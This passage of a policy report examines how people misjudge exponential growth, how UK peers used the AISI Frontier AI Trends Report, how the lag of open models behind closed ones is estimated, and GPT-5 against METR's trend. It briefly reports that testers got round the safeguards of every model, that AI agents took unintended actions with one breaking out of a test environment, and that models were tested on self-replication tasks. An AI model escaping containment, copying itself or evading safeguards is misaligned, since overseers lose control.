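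In both groups that estimated a time, the median estimate for the fast epidemic was exactly 30 days, the correct answer. This result alone would prove little, because a month is an obvious guess. But students given the doubling time also had a correct median estimate for the slow epidemic, 80 days, which is a much less obvious number.

Officials will rarely have numbers as easy to work with as those in the experiment, though. Going from about a thousand to a million takes ten doublings, so anyone who knows that ten doublings make roughly a thousandfold increase can multiply ten by three days and get 30 days.

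The advantage of asking about time also depends on how many doublings people have to project. In 30 days, the fast epidemic doubles ten times and the slow one fewer than four times. For the slow epidemic, giving the growth rate as a doubling time instead of a percentage made more difference than asking about time instead of cases. With a doubling time of five months, four doublings take 20 months and ten take just over four years, so dates should help most with rules that take longest to put in place.

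Knowing about the bias doesn't protect people from it. In both groups that estimated cases, most students guessed too low for the fast epidemic. Yet when Schonger and Sele asked them afterwards how most of the others had answered, more than 80% said too low. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) reanalyses the same data, so it isn't a second test of the result.

### Whether a better understanding changes opinions

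Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, tested whether people who understand the virus's growth better also want different policies. They ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the past five days. They remembered cases as growing in a nearly straight line, guessing too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

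In the second study, half the participants first read three sentences telling them that US cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly assume steady growth. This partly corrected their guesses, and they supported social distancing more than the other half ($p = 0.019$). The sentences combined a warning with a doubling time, so the study can't show which of the two worked.

The third study is closer to a briefing because it concerns the future. Participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated what the number would be in 15 days. Half estimated this directly. The others first estimated the number after three, six, nine and 12 days, and their final estimates were 173% higher than the direct estimates. They also supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly ($p = 0.024$).

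Both groups had the doubling time, so having it is not enough. People also need to apply it step by step. Going step by step made no difference in the experiments of the 1970s, probably because people were repeating a multiplier they had already underestimated. Lammers and colleagues, by contrast, gave participants the correct multiplier and made each step exactly one doubling long.

The effect on guesses is well supported. The effect on policy opinions is less certain because both $p$-values are only moderately small. However, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a German research note, also reports that reducing the bias can increase support for distancing.

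### Linear and logarithmic charts

Evaluators usually show officials a chart as well as a sentence. METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth is a straight line. *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) showed 2,074 US residents a chart of American COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. About half saw it on an ordinary linear scale and the rest on a logarithmic one.

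Participants then had to say which of two periods, each about a week long, had the larger increase in deaths. The regression results imply that about 84% of those who saw the linear chart answered correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic chart. With made-up data about an unfamiliar infection, the figures were 92% and 10%. Most people who saw the logarithmic chart evidently took a steeper line to mean more deaths.

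However, the question favours the linear chart because it is about how many deaths each period added, which a linear scale shows directly and a logarithmic one does not. Romano and colleagues didn't ask when deaths were growing fastest in percentage terms. An official looking at an AI trend mainly needs to know whether the pace has changed, which a logarithmic chart shows well.

The linear group also predicted total deaths a week later more accurately: about 41% gave an accurate answer, against 30% of the logarithmic group. Romano and colleagues classed more than half of the answers in each group as unreasonable, and the logarithmic group tended to guess higher. In other experiments, people did better with the logarithmic scale. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler and colleagues, 2021) analysed about 2,400 predictions by some 120 people. Predictions from linear charts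 were much too low, especially late in an epidemic, while those from logarithmic charts were close to the true values.

A likely explanation is that American deaths were no longer growing exponentially at a constant rate by mid-April. They rose from 39,014 to 54,256 in the week that participants had to predict, and extending the end of the curve on the linear chart in a straight line would have worked fairly well. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, found that 521 participants extended linear trends precisely but underestimated noisy exponential ones. The better chart for predictions is therefore the one on which the real trend is straight, but nobody knows in advance which one that will be.

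The evidence that the scale changes people's policy preferences is weak. Romano and colleagues first compared the two groups without adjustment and found no significant difference in support for closing businesses, how long to keep them closed, willingness to wear masks, or support for a tax to pay for masks. Differences appeared only after they adjusted for other variables. The linear group then wanted businesses closed about two weeks longer, for example, but supported the closures less. These variables included how worried people were and how well they had understood the chart, both of which the chart may have influenced. Adjusting for such variables can create spurious differences.

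Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, surveyed 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020 and showed them a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. The three groups gave essentially the same answers about staying at home and about when people would return to work. The survey came before the American study and asked different questions, so it isn't strictly a failed replication. It also left little room for an effect, because 54% of respondents gave staying at home the highest possible score. Romano and colleagues cite another study, run a week after theirs, that found an effect on policy preferences.

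### One briefing line, written three ways

Suppose that in January 2027 the best AI models can complete 80% of hacking tasks that take an expert two hours, and that this length has been doubling every five months. Both figures are invented. An evaluator could tell a minister about them in any of these ways:

| Form | Briefing line |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "The best AI models can reliably do hacking tasks that take an expert two hours, and that length is growing by 15% a month." |
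| Doubling time | "The best AI models can reliably do hacking tasks that take an expert two hours, and that length is doubling every five months." |
| Date | "The best AI models can reliably do hacking tasks that take an expert two hours, and at the current pace that will be 32 hours by September 2028." |

A monthly percentage is the worst way to state the growth rate because it hides the compounding. The experiment with Swiss students shows how readily people leave that out. A minister who adds 15% of two hours every month will expect eight hours by September 2028, a quarter of the figure projected with compounding.

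A doubling time shows that growth compounds but doesn't tell a minister when anything important will happen. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to epidemics, gives the example of an Olympic swimming pool that starts with one drop of water, which then doubles every ten seconds. The pool is only about 1.5% full after five minutes and overflows a minute later. The doubling time is the same throughout, so nobody can tell whether there is time to act without knowing the size of the pool. A doubling time also implies that growth is still exponential. *On COVID-19 Modelling* advises the media to say, whenever they report a doubling time, that it only makes sense during exponential growth.

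The experiments support giving the minister a date, but the Swiss students worked out a time for themselves, whereas the minister is given one. The minister can't miscalculate a date that is already provided, but may also learn less about the growth behind it, and may not realise that 32 hours would become 64 only five months later.

Giving a single date also hides uncertainty. Models would reach 32 hours in May 2028 if the doubling time is four months, but not until January 2029 if it is six. More importantly, the date is a forecast, so it needs the most evidence of any form, even though people understand it best.

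A good briefing would combine the two: "The length of hacking tasks that the best AI models can reliably do has doubled about every five months since 2025, and is now two hours. If it keeps doubling every four to six months, it will reach 32 hours between May 2028 and January 2029." If the minister wants to see how the growth gets there, the evaluator can add the intermediate steps of four, eight and 16 hours.

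### From infections to time horizons, and from students to officials

Participants in these experiments already knew what an infected person is, so they only had to understand the growth. A minister reading about AI trends also has to understand the quantity that is growing, and the COVID-19 studies did not test whether people understand a success rate or a task length measured in human working time. The British ministers' letter of April 2026 said that "capabilities" were doubling, and readers who understood doubling perfectly would still not have known what quantity that meant.

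An exponential trend can slow even when people understand it correctly. In late March 2020, Lammers and colleagues told Americans, correctly, that cases were doubling every three days. By the third week of April, American deaths were taking about 15 days to double. Deaths and cases are different measures, but growth had slowed, and anyone who had extended the March rate for a month would have expected a thousandfold increase. Lammers and colleagues also found that people who expect more growth support stronger measures. An evaluator who explains a trend well will therefore probably increase support for acting on it, whether or not the trend lasts.

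None of these experiments tested officials or legislators. Schonger and Sele describe their students, many of whom studied law or medicine, as the kind of people who might one day hold elected office, but the students' median age was 23. The closest evidence about politicians concerns errors other than misreading growth. *Politicians Not Immune* summarises experiments in which serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone as ordinary citizens to several common errors of judgement. This gives no reason to expect politicians to read growth better than students do, though officials with statistical training might.

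A government could find out by randomly giving each of its civil servants one of the three briefing lines and asking what models will be able to do in two years. Schonger and Sele calculated that they needed 97 people per group to detect a difference of 20 percentage points, so testing three versions would take about 290 civil servants a few minutes each.

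## The UK Frontier AI Trends Report and its use in Parliament

Without such an experiment, debates in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, give a rough idea of what politicians take from a report on the pace of AI progress. AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Between January and July 2026, members of the Lords (peers) discussed advanced AI in at least seven debates and question sessions, but no speaker in any of them cited a measured rate of progress.

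The report draws on two years of tests on more than 30 models. According to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The public version combines the results and names no model or company, because AISI wanted to show trends rather than rank products.

According to the UK government's press release, AISI did not intend to make policy recommendations, and the findings are neither "a prediction about the future" nor an assessment of real-world risks. AISI also tells readers not to treat the report as a forecast, but it comes close to making one when it says it is plausible that the trend will lead in the coming years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

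### Speed as a series of dates

Apart from the eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks, the report conveys speed mostly through threshold crossings and rising success rates.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10% success in early 2024 | 50% in 2025 |
| Expert-level cyber tasks | No model had completed one | First completed in 2025 |
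| Software tasks that take a person over an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | Below PhD-level experts in 2022 | Above them since early 2024 |
| Open-ended chemistry questions | Below PhD-level experts | Above them since the third quarter of 2024 |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% by summer 2025 |

Results like these are easier to grasp than a doubling time, but an official can't extend them into the future. Success on apprentice-level tasks rose by about 40 percentage points in under two years. Another rise of that size would take it to 90%, and the one after that would take it to 130%, which is impossible.

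The thresholds also differ a lot in how much a model must do to cross them. For the expert-level cyber tasks, one success was enough, and AISI normally gives each model ten attempts at each task. If there were ten expert tasks and a model had a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it would succeed at least once 63% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). Crossing this threshold in 2025 therefore shows that a model can sometimes do expert-level tasks, but not that it can do them reliably.

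For biology and chemistry, the threshold is the average score of people with PhDs or equivalent experience. They scored only 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry ones, because AISI made both tests hard. AISI reports that models now exceed the expert baseline by up to 60%, but this is relative to the experts' score, so the best biology result is about 61% ($0.38 \times 1.6$). A minister who hears that AI has "far surpassed" PhD-level experts probably imagines something more impressive. Models have also progressed on tasks closer to laboratory work. In late 2024 they first wrote experimental instructions that AISI's graders judged feasible, and AISI confirmed some of these in a laboratory. But the models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

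AISI's charts follow the best result so far, so the line can rise or stay flat but never fall. This makes a crossing easy to see, but a lucky score stays on the chart until a better model replaces it. AISI calculates the standard error of a score as

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks and $s$ measures how much the success rate varies between them. With 64 tasks and $s = 0.4$, the standard error is five percentage points. If five models could each complete 45% of such tasks in the long run, the best of their five scores would be about 51% on average, and the chart would show a crossing of the halfway mark that none of them had really made. AISI's dating of models works in the other direction. It sometimes tested a later version of an older model but plotted the result at the original release date, which makes early models look better and progress slower.

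Some of the wording is less precise than the measurements. AISI's summary says at the start that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months", and explains only later that this refers to the length of cyber tasks. Ministers were similarly imprecise when they later wrote, in April 2026, that "capabilities" were doubling. The government's press release also describes the expert-level cyber task as needing "up to" ten years of experience, but AISI had written "over" ten.

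The press release's least careful claim is about safeguards, the measures that stop people from misusing a model. It reports a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between generations of models in the time AISI needed to get round their safeguards. The figure comes from two models released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to get round the safeguards on one and more than seven hours on the other. Two models can't establish a trend, and AISI cautions that progress on safeguards can look rapid or very slow depending on which systems and kinds of misuse it tests.

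### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI also expresses speed as a lag, the number of months that open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model can be used only through the company that runs it. In its report, AISI mostly writes "open-source", which strictly means that the developer has published the code and training process too.

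To calculate it, AISI takes a closed model that led the field and looks for the first open model with an equal or better score on the same test:

$$\text{lag} = \text{release date of that open model} - \text{release date of the closed model}$$

Suppose a closed model scores 50 in January, and open models score 46 in April and 52 in July. The July model is the first open model to reach 50, so the lag is six months. AISI repeats this calculation for successive closed models to see whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

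In December 2025 AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the leading models. The four-month figure comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combined eight benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The eight-month figure, which AISI treats as an upper bound, comes from METR's time-horizon tasks. AISI suggests that the figures may differ because developers trailing the leaders tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or because open models are weaker at long tasks. In either case, the eight-month figure would be more relevant to an official worried about cyberattacks, which take many steps.

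Later estimates of the gap in cyber skills are close to this range. AISI has since put it at four to seven months, and Epoch AI put it at six to seven in October 2026. Whether the gap is closing is much less clear than its size. AISI's summary says that it narrowed over two years, while the detailed section says that the steady narrowing ended in January 2025 and that the direction since then depends on the test.

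The method can make the lag look too short because it leaves out closed models whose lag was still unknown. Open models had not yet matched some recent closed models when AISI stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2025. A closed model released five months before the cut-off counts towards the average only if an open model matched it within those five months, so the average favours models that open developers caught quickly.

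Open models can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows, because the gap also depends on how fast the best models improve. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every $d$ months and open models are $L$ months behind, the closed models' horizon is $2^{L/d}$ times as long as the open models'. At AISI's cyber doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means a horizon 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If the doubling time were eight months, the same lag would mean a horizon 1.4 to 1.8 times as long.

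The lag is most useful to officials for estimating how long restricting a dangerous model delays the spread of its abilities. AISI describes this delay as part of an "adaptation buffer", the period between defenders learning of an ability and attackers being able to use it in practice. Once an equally able open model is released, users can remove its safeguards cheaply and the developer can't recall it. On these estimates, the buffer is between four and eight months.

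This buffer is shorter than the nine months the EU needed for its 2026 amendment of the AI Act. An official who starts drafting a rule when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability should therefore expect an open model to have the same ability before the rule applies. Preparations that take weeks, such as fixing weaknesses in software, fit into the buffer much better.

The estimate has limits as a planning figure. It is an average, and open models will probably take longer to match a closed model that is far ahead of the trend, as Claude Mythos Preview was. It also assumes that nobody can misuse the closed model before open models catch up. AISI found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested, so restricting a model to a few trusted customers should delay misuse for longer than releasing it widely and relying on safeguards.

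### From "not a forecast" to "almost certain"

On 26 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked how the government planned to regulate superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds the most capable people. Later in the session, another peer asked about the risks to jobs and the economy. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister, answered that AISI had reported a sharp rise in capabilities over the past 18 months, "with continued growth almost certain", according to *Superintelligent AI* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

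The public report from the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the sharp rise that Lloyd mentioned, but it doesn't include her near-certain prediction. AISI concluded that "uncertainties remain about the trajectory" and wrote in the summary that the trends "are not guaranteed to continue", but that people must take seriously the possibility that they will. Lloyd didn't name the report, so she may have meant another AISI assessment.

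Lloyd's version is also vaguer than AISI's because it gives no rate. It would hold whether the length of tasks doubled every five months or every five years, so it was almost bound to come true, and it did within three months, when AISI tested Mythos Preview. But peers couldn't tell from it how soon they might need to act. Lloyd could have told them: "In government tests, the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete has been doubling at least every eight months. We don't know whether that will continue."

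Lloyd was more cautious about where the growth would lead. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2025), a written answer from December, described "considerable debate and uncertainty" around AGI and superintelligence. Three days after the January session, she told peers that nobody can be sure how AI will develop over the next five, ten or 20 years. This is consistent with being confident that AI will improve. But Lloyd said "almost certain" in a session about superintelligence, where a listener could easily think she meant that superintelligence was almost certain.

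### What peers cited instead of a rate

The table shows what speakers in all seven sessions used to describe the pace of AI, and who expressed doubt.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Dates and forecasts cited | Doubts expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Keeping advanced AI safe and controllable | Lord Fairfax and Lord Leong: 2030 | Baroness Bennett |
| 22 January | Preparing for rapidly advancing AI | Lord Pitkeathley: the *AI 2027* scenario | None |
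| 26 January | Regulating superintelligent AI | Baroness Lloyd: continued growth "almost certain" | Baroness Lloyd, on whether superintelligence is achievable |
| 29 January | An international moratorium on superintelligence | Lord Clement-Jones: five to ten years | Lord Patel; Lord Tarassenko, reporting another expert's view |
| 3 February | When superintelligence will arrive | Lord Leong: 2030; Lord Ranger: 2040 to 2045 | Lord Ranger |
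| 4 June | A general law on AI | Lord Tarassenko: self-improving AI more likely than not by 2028 | None |
| 16 July | AI legislation | None | None |

Peers used numbers when they discussed AI on 8 January, three weeks after AISI's report came out (Hansard, 2026). Fairfax cited an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Fairfax thought there might be five years in which to act, and Baroness Cass feared there was less time. Leong, answering for the government, mentioned that AISI had tested more than 30 models but gave none of the results.

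The question on 22 January was about rapid AI progress. Lord Markham complained that "traditional methods of governance cannot keep pace with the speed of AI", and Leong promised regulation that would evolve "in lockstep" with the technology (Hansard). Neither said how fast AI was advancing. The eight-month doubling time would have helped Markham's case, since it implies that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete grows nearly threefold in a year.

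Hunt was the only peer to quote AISI's report directly, in the sessions of 26 and 29 January. Both times he quoted its worst case, in which unintended AI behaviour could lead to a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The quotation is accurate, but AISI goes on to call this outcome uncertain. Hunt could have used a measurement from the same part of the report. On 11 test tasks related to self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, the best success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in about two and a half years. AISI adds that the tasks are simplified and that models would be unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world. The House would have learned much more about the risk from this result and its caveat than from the worst case.

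The experts' dates are hard to use. In the same session on 3 February, Leong attributed 2030 to "some experts" and Ranger attributed 2040 to 2045 to "most experts", but neither named any of them. The dates may not even refer to the same event, because Leong was talking about AI exceeding human capabilities and Ranger about AGI and "the singularity". Viscount Camrose had asked in January for an agreed definition of AGI for this reason. Peers can't check a date for an undefined event, so it is less useful to them than a doubling time, because anyone can ask what a doubling time measures.

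Dates also change as people repeat them. According to Hansard, Baroness Berger thanked Leong for his answer as though he had told her to expect superintelligent AI within "the next couple of years". He had given this as the view of some experts, with a date up to four years away. Leong then made a similar slip, saying that AISI had run more than 30 tests in "the last couple of months", apparently referring to the 30 or so models it had tested in two years.

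In the same session, Lord Tarassenko came closest to citing a rate of progress. He cited the finding of the second *International AI Safety Report*, published that day, that AI was improving "more quickly than anticipated". This describes the trend relative to expectations, not its speed. He asked for a group of experts to study the effects of the increasing pace. Leong replied by describing AISI's tests.

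By the debate on 4 June, peers had newer figures available in the ministers' April letter and AISI's May post on cyber tasks. Lord Holmes of Richmond opened the debate by asking about the case for a general AI law, according to Hansard. In the Westminster Brief transcript, speakers refer repeatedly to one model, Claude Mythos, but never mention either figure. Tarassenko cited Anthropic's prediction that AI able to improve itself was more likely than not by 2028. The minister called Mythos "a significant step-up" in cyber capabilities.

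Mythos was a vivid example and its tests mattered, but opponents of a new law could also cite it. One peer argued against more regulation, taking Anthropic's decision to let AISI test Mythos as a sign that companies have commercial reasons to put safety first.

The source of the peers' briefings is a likelier explanation than the short speaking time, which was four minutes each on 29 January and less in June, because a doubling time can be stated in one sentence. Fairfax, Hunt and Baroness Foster all thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support, and Baroness Ritchie mentioned its briefings. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, so the danger of extinction matters more to its case than the length of hacking tasks AI can complete. AISI's decision to recommend nothing may also have contributed. It protected AISI's neutrality, but it left peers to work out for themselves why a doubling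 time of eight months should matter to a law.

### Who doubted the trend?

The sceptics did not dispute any of AISI's measurements. Baroness Bennett thought that systems like today's language models would never reach human-level intelligence without some kind of physical body. In the 29 January debate, Tarassenko reported a similar view from Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, that language is only a small part of intelligence and superintelligence is a long way off. Patel agreed that the dangers were real but thought "the timelines are long".

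All of them could be right even if AISI's trend continues for years, because models could learn to carry out week-long cyberattacks without getting any closer to general intelligence. The peers who expect superintelligence by 2030 can't rely on AISI's figures either. The debates were mostly about superintelligence, while AISI had measured something narrower and more immediate. That narrower evidence is more useful for a law on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

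Baroness Harding suggested a way to legislate without settling these arguments. In the early 1980s, a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos for more than 14 days. At the time, they could keep an embryo alive for only about two days. The limit has lasted 40 years because it was based on what people considered acceptable, not on what was technically possible. Parliament could similarly set a limit for AI before any model reaches it. Harding criticised AISI for asking what models can do and not what they should do. But Parliament would still need AISI's tests to know how close models are to such a limit and how long it has to prepare.

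### A rate in writing, and no law

On 7 September 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told both Houses of Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), that the length of cyber tasks AI models "could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024", and that most recent models were well ahead of that trend. The statement followed a summer in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had taken serious actions that their operators had not intended, and one had broken out of an isolated test environment.

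Narayan's statement is much better than the ministers' letter of April. He names the quantity and the starting date, attributes the result to AISI tests published in May, and makes no forecast. Rounding 4.7 months to five does no harm. He didn't explain that "reliably" meant an 80% success rate, or mention AISI's July finding that the trend is steeper when models have a larger budget.

The rate served as background and didn't determine any of the measures. Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on biological security and one to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He also promised to consider whether official cyber security guidance should cover autonomous AI in more detail. None of these measures had a deadline tied to the doubling time.

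The UK still has no law aimed at the most advanced AI models. The Labour government promised "binding regulation" on their developers in its 2024 election manifesto. In January 2026, Clement-Jones complained that it had published neither a consultation nor a draft. The King's Speech in May 2026, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, left out the promised regulation but included a bill to let businesses test new technology under relaxed rules. Ministers have defended the lack of a law by arguing that AI has so many uses that existing regulators should each control its use in their own field. On 16 July, in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister said only that the government would act if it found gaps in the law.

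The summer's incidents changed this a little. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. They were considering how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

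On 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law to slow or regulate the most advanced AI. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. Reynolds also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). His main worry was that companies might withhold their best models from Britain in response.

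Reynolds's argument doesn't depend on how fast AI advances, so better evidence of the trend wouldn't rebut it. The disagreement is about bargaining power. Constantin reports that officials fear a new regulator could make AISI lose its early access to American models, which would also weaken the tests it uses to measure trends. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Tarassenko argued in June that the present arrangement is also fragile, because a future government could close AISI overnight unless a law protects it.

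AISI's lag estimate helps show what Britain would lose if companies withheld their closed models. British users could turn to open models, which are perhaps four to eight months behind. The gap would be a nuisance for most businesses, but more serious for the people defending British networks, because attackers elsewhere might still have access to the better models.

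## GPT-5 in August 2025: one release judged against the trend

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, many commentators took it as a sign that AI progress was stalling. METR's measurements put the model almost exactly on the existing trend. Eight months later, Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm that progress was speeding up, and people were again generalizing from a single model.

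### The launch and the reaction in Washington

Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* reports that the software choosing which version of the model answered each question was broken, usage limits were tight, and many users disliked the model's new personality. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things". These were mostly faults in the product rather than limits of the model.

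The name was a bigger problem, because OpenAI had taught people to expect a much larger model with each new GPT number, and GPT-5 was not significantly bigger than its predecessors. Transformer argued that OpenAI would once have called it something like 4.5, and that giving the GPT-5 name to o3, released in April, might have avoided the disappointment. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* complained that Washington was quickly deciding that GPT-5 was a failure and that AI would not get much better.

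On 9 August, David Sacks, then the White House special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported the post, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints it. Sacks meant predictions that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent. He argued that, instead, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were specialising.

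Sacks did not claim that progress had slowed, although Transformer presents his post as part of the slowdown story. He praised "strong improvement" across the top companies and warned that the situation could change, and he didn't mention GPT-5. His main claim was about the gap between companies, which METR's trend doesn't measure. If time horizons double every seven months, a company three months behind the leader has a horizon about three-quarters as long. Companies can therefore stay close together while all improve quickly.

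Sacks was still too quick to call the predictions wrong. The *AI 2027* scenario, for example, put its most dramatic events two years later. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* quotes Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, who went further and called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". It also quotes a reply, which points out that OpenAI had chosen to give the GPT-5 name to a cheap, fast model. The company could have used the name four months earlier for o3, or saved it for the experimental model that had just won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

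### No leap, but on trend

METR gave GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On the same tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in METR's later list, and OpenAI had released it only 113 days earlier. With a doubling time of 210 days, horizons should have grown over that period by a factor of

$$2^{113/210} \approx 1.45$$

An on-trend successor to o3 therefore needed a horizon of about 136 minutes, which is almost exactly what METR measured.

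Users would hardly notice the improvement from o3 to GPT-5. On a METR curve with a steepness of 0.6, if o3 completes a task 50% of the time, GPT-5 completes it about 58% of the time. The change since GPT-4 was much larger. GPT-4 would have succeeded about 6% of the time on a task that GPT-5 completes half the time. GPT-5 would have looked like an enormous leap if OpenAI had released nothing in between, but people had already used o1, o3 and several rival models.

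Altman told Congress in May 2023 that gradual releases give people and institutions time to adjust. Gradual releases also make each step easy to dismiss.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps.

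The 2025 figure depends heavily on o3. Greenblatt notes that the data also fit a one-time bump at o3, followed by growth close to the historical rate. He dated o3 to its public release in April 2025, but OpenAI had demonstrated it in December 2024. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that the results in December were well beyond what people anticipated. Using the earlier date would move some of the progress from 2025 to 2024.

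Greenblatt was disappointed too. He had thought horizons might reach eight hours by then, nearly two doublings beyond GPT-5's. He moved somewhat towards Sacks's view, cutting his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from around 25% to 15%. When a reader asked whether he was inferring too much from one model, he replied that the launch had prompted him to write, but most of his evidence came from the rest of the year.

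### Opus 4.5 and the models after it

Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years. That now looks too long, since METR's November 2026 update found about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Nobody could have established this from the first one or two releases after the forecast.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, 109 days after GPT-5, with a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, twice GPT-5's. This seemed to prove that progress had sped up. Two months later, METR published results for the same models on its revised tasks. The table gives the doubling time implied by each pair of models.

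| Models compared | Days between releases | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-5 | 113 | 204 days | 137 days |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 102 days | 188 days |
| o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 222 | 137 days | 158 days |

GPT-5 is the disappointing release and Opus 4.5 the impressive one on the old tasks, but the results on the new tasks reverse this. The results from the two sets of tasks agree much better over the full 222 days, because an error in GPT-5's horizon does not affect the comparison over that period.

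Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, with a horizon interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if GPT-5's horizon on the new tasks were known exactly, that interval would allow any doubling time between 43 and 319 days. Greenblatt's forecast implied a horizon of about 7.5 hours by then, which is inside the interval. Mythos Preview is even weaker evidence of a new rate, because METR could only say that its horizon was at least 16 hours.

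AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that two forecasters cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. They cited METR's revised trend and had added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. This evidence is a sounder basis for revising a forecast than one launch, though it still covers only a short run of models.

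### When has the rate changed?

How long a trend needs to settle can be estimated from the scatter of the points. Suppose $n$ models come out at even intervals over $T$ months, and each misses the true line by about $s$ doublings. The standard error of the fitted growth rate, in doublings per month, is then

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{T}\sqrt{\frac{12(n-1)}{n(n+1)}}$$

GPT-5's 95% interval on the old tasks, from 68 to 281 minutes, covers about two doublings. A 95% interval is about four standard errors wide, so $s$ is roughly 0.5. The table shows what an evaluator could conclude after measuring a doubling time of four months.

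| Models | Period | Doubling times consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 1.7 months to no growth at all |
| 6 | 6 months | 2.2 to 20 months |
| 12 | 6 months | 2.5 to 10 months |
| 6 | 12 months | 2.9 to 6.6 months |
| 6 | 18 months | 3.2 to 5.4 months |

Only the last two rows rule out the old doubling time of seven months. Waiting longer helps more than testing more models. The calculation is rough because it ignores errors the models share from being tested on the same tasks.

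A reasonable rule is for evaluators to tell officials that the rate has changed only after testing at least six flagship models from leading companies, released over at least a year, and only if the 95% interval for the new rate excludes the old rate. The result should also hold when the evaluator leaves out any one model, and preferably on a second set of tasks. Flagship models that set no record should count too, because a stalled field produces no new records.

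The same rule applies to slowdowns. If progress had stopped completely the day GPT-5 launched, it would have taken six model releases over more than eight months to distinguish the stall from a seven-month doubling time. Sacks posted two days after the launch, too soon for the data to show even a complete stall.

The evidence for the speed-up in METR's data built up gradually. On the old tasks, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run figure of 196. On the new tasks it is 107 to 161 days, which excludes that figure. The newer estimate is based on 11 models, released over more than two and a half years, that each led the field when it came out. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a separate analysis, estimates a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Given these estimates and the November 2026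 results on longer tasks, advisers can now tell an official that progress is faster than the old seven-month trend. In August 2025, that was only a plausible interpretation of results from a few models.

Officials don't need to wait a year to act on a dangerous ability, though, because one model is enough to demonstrate it.

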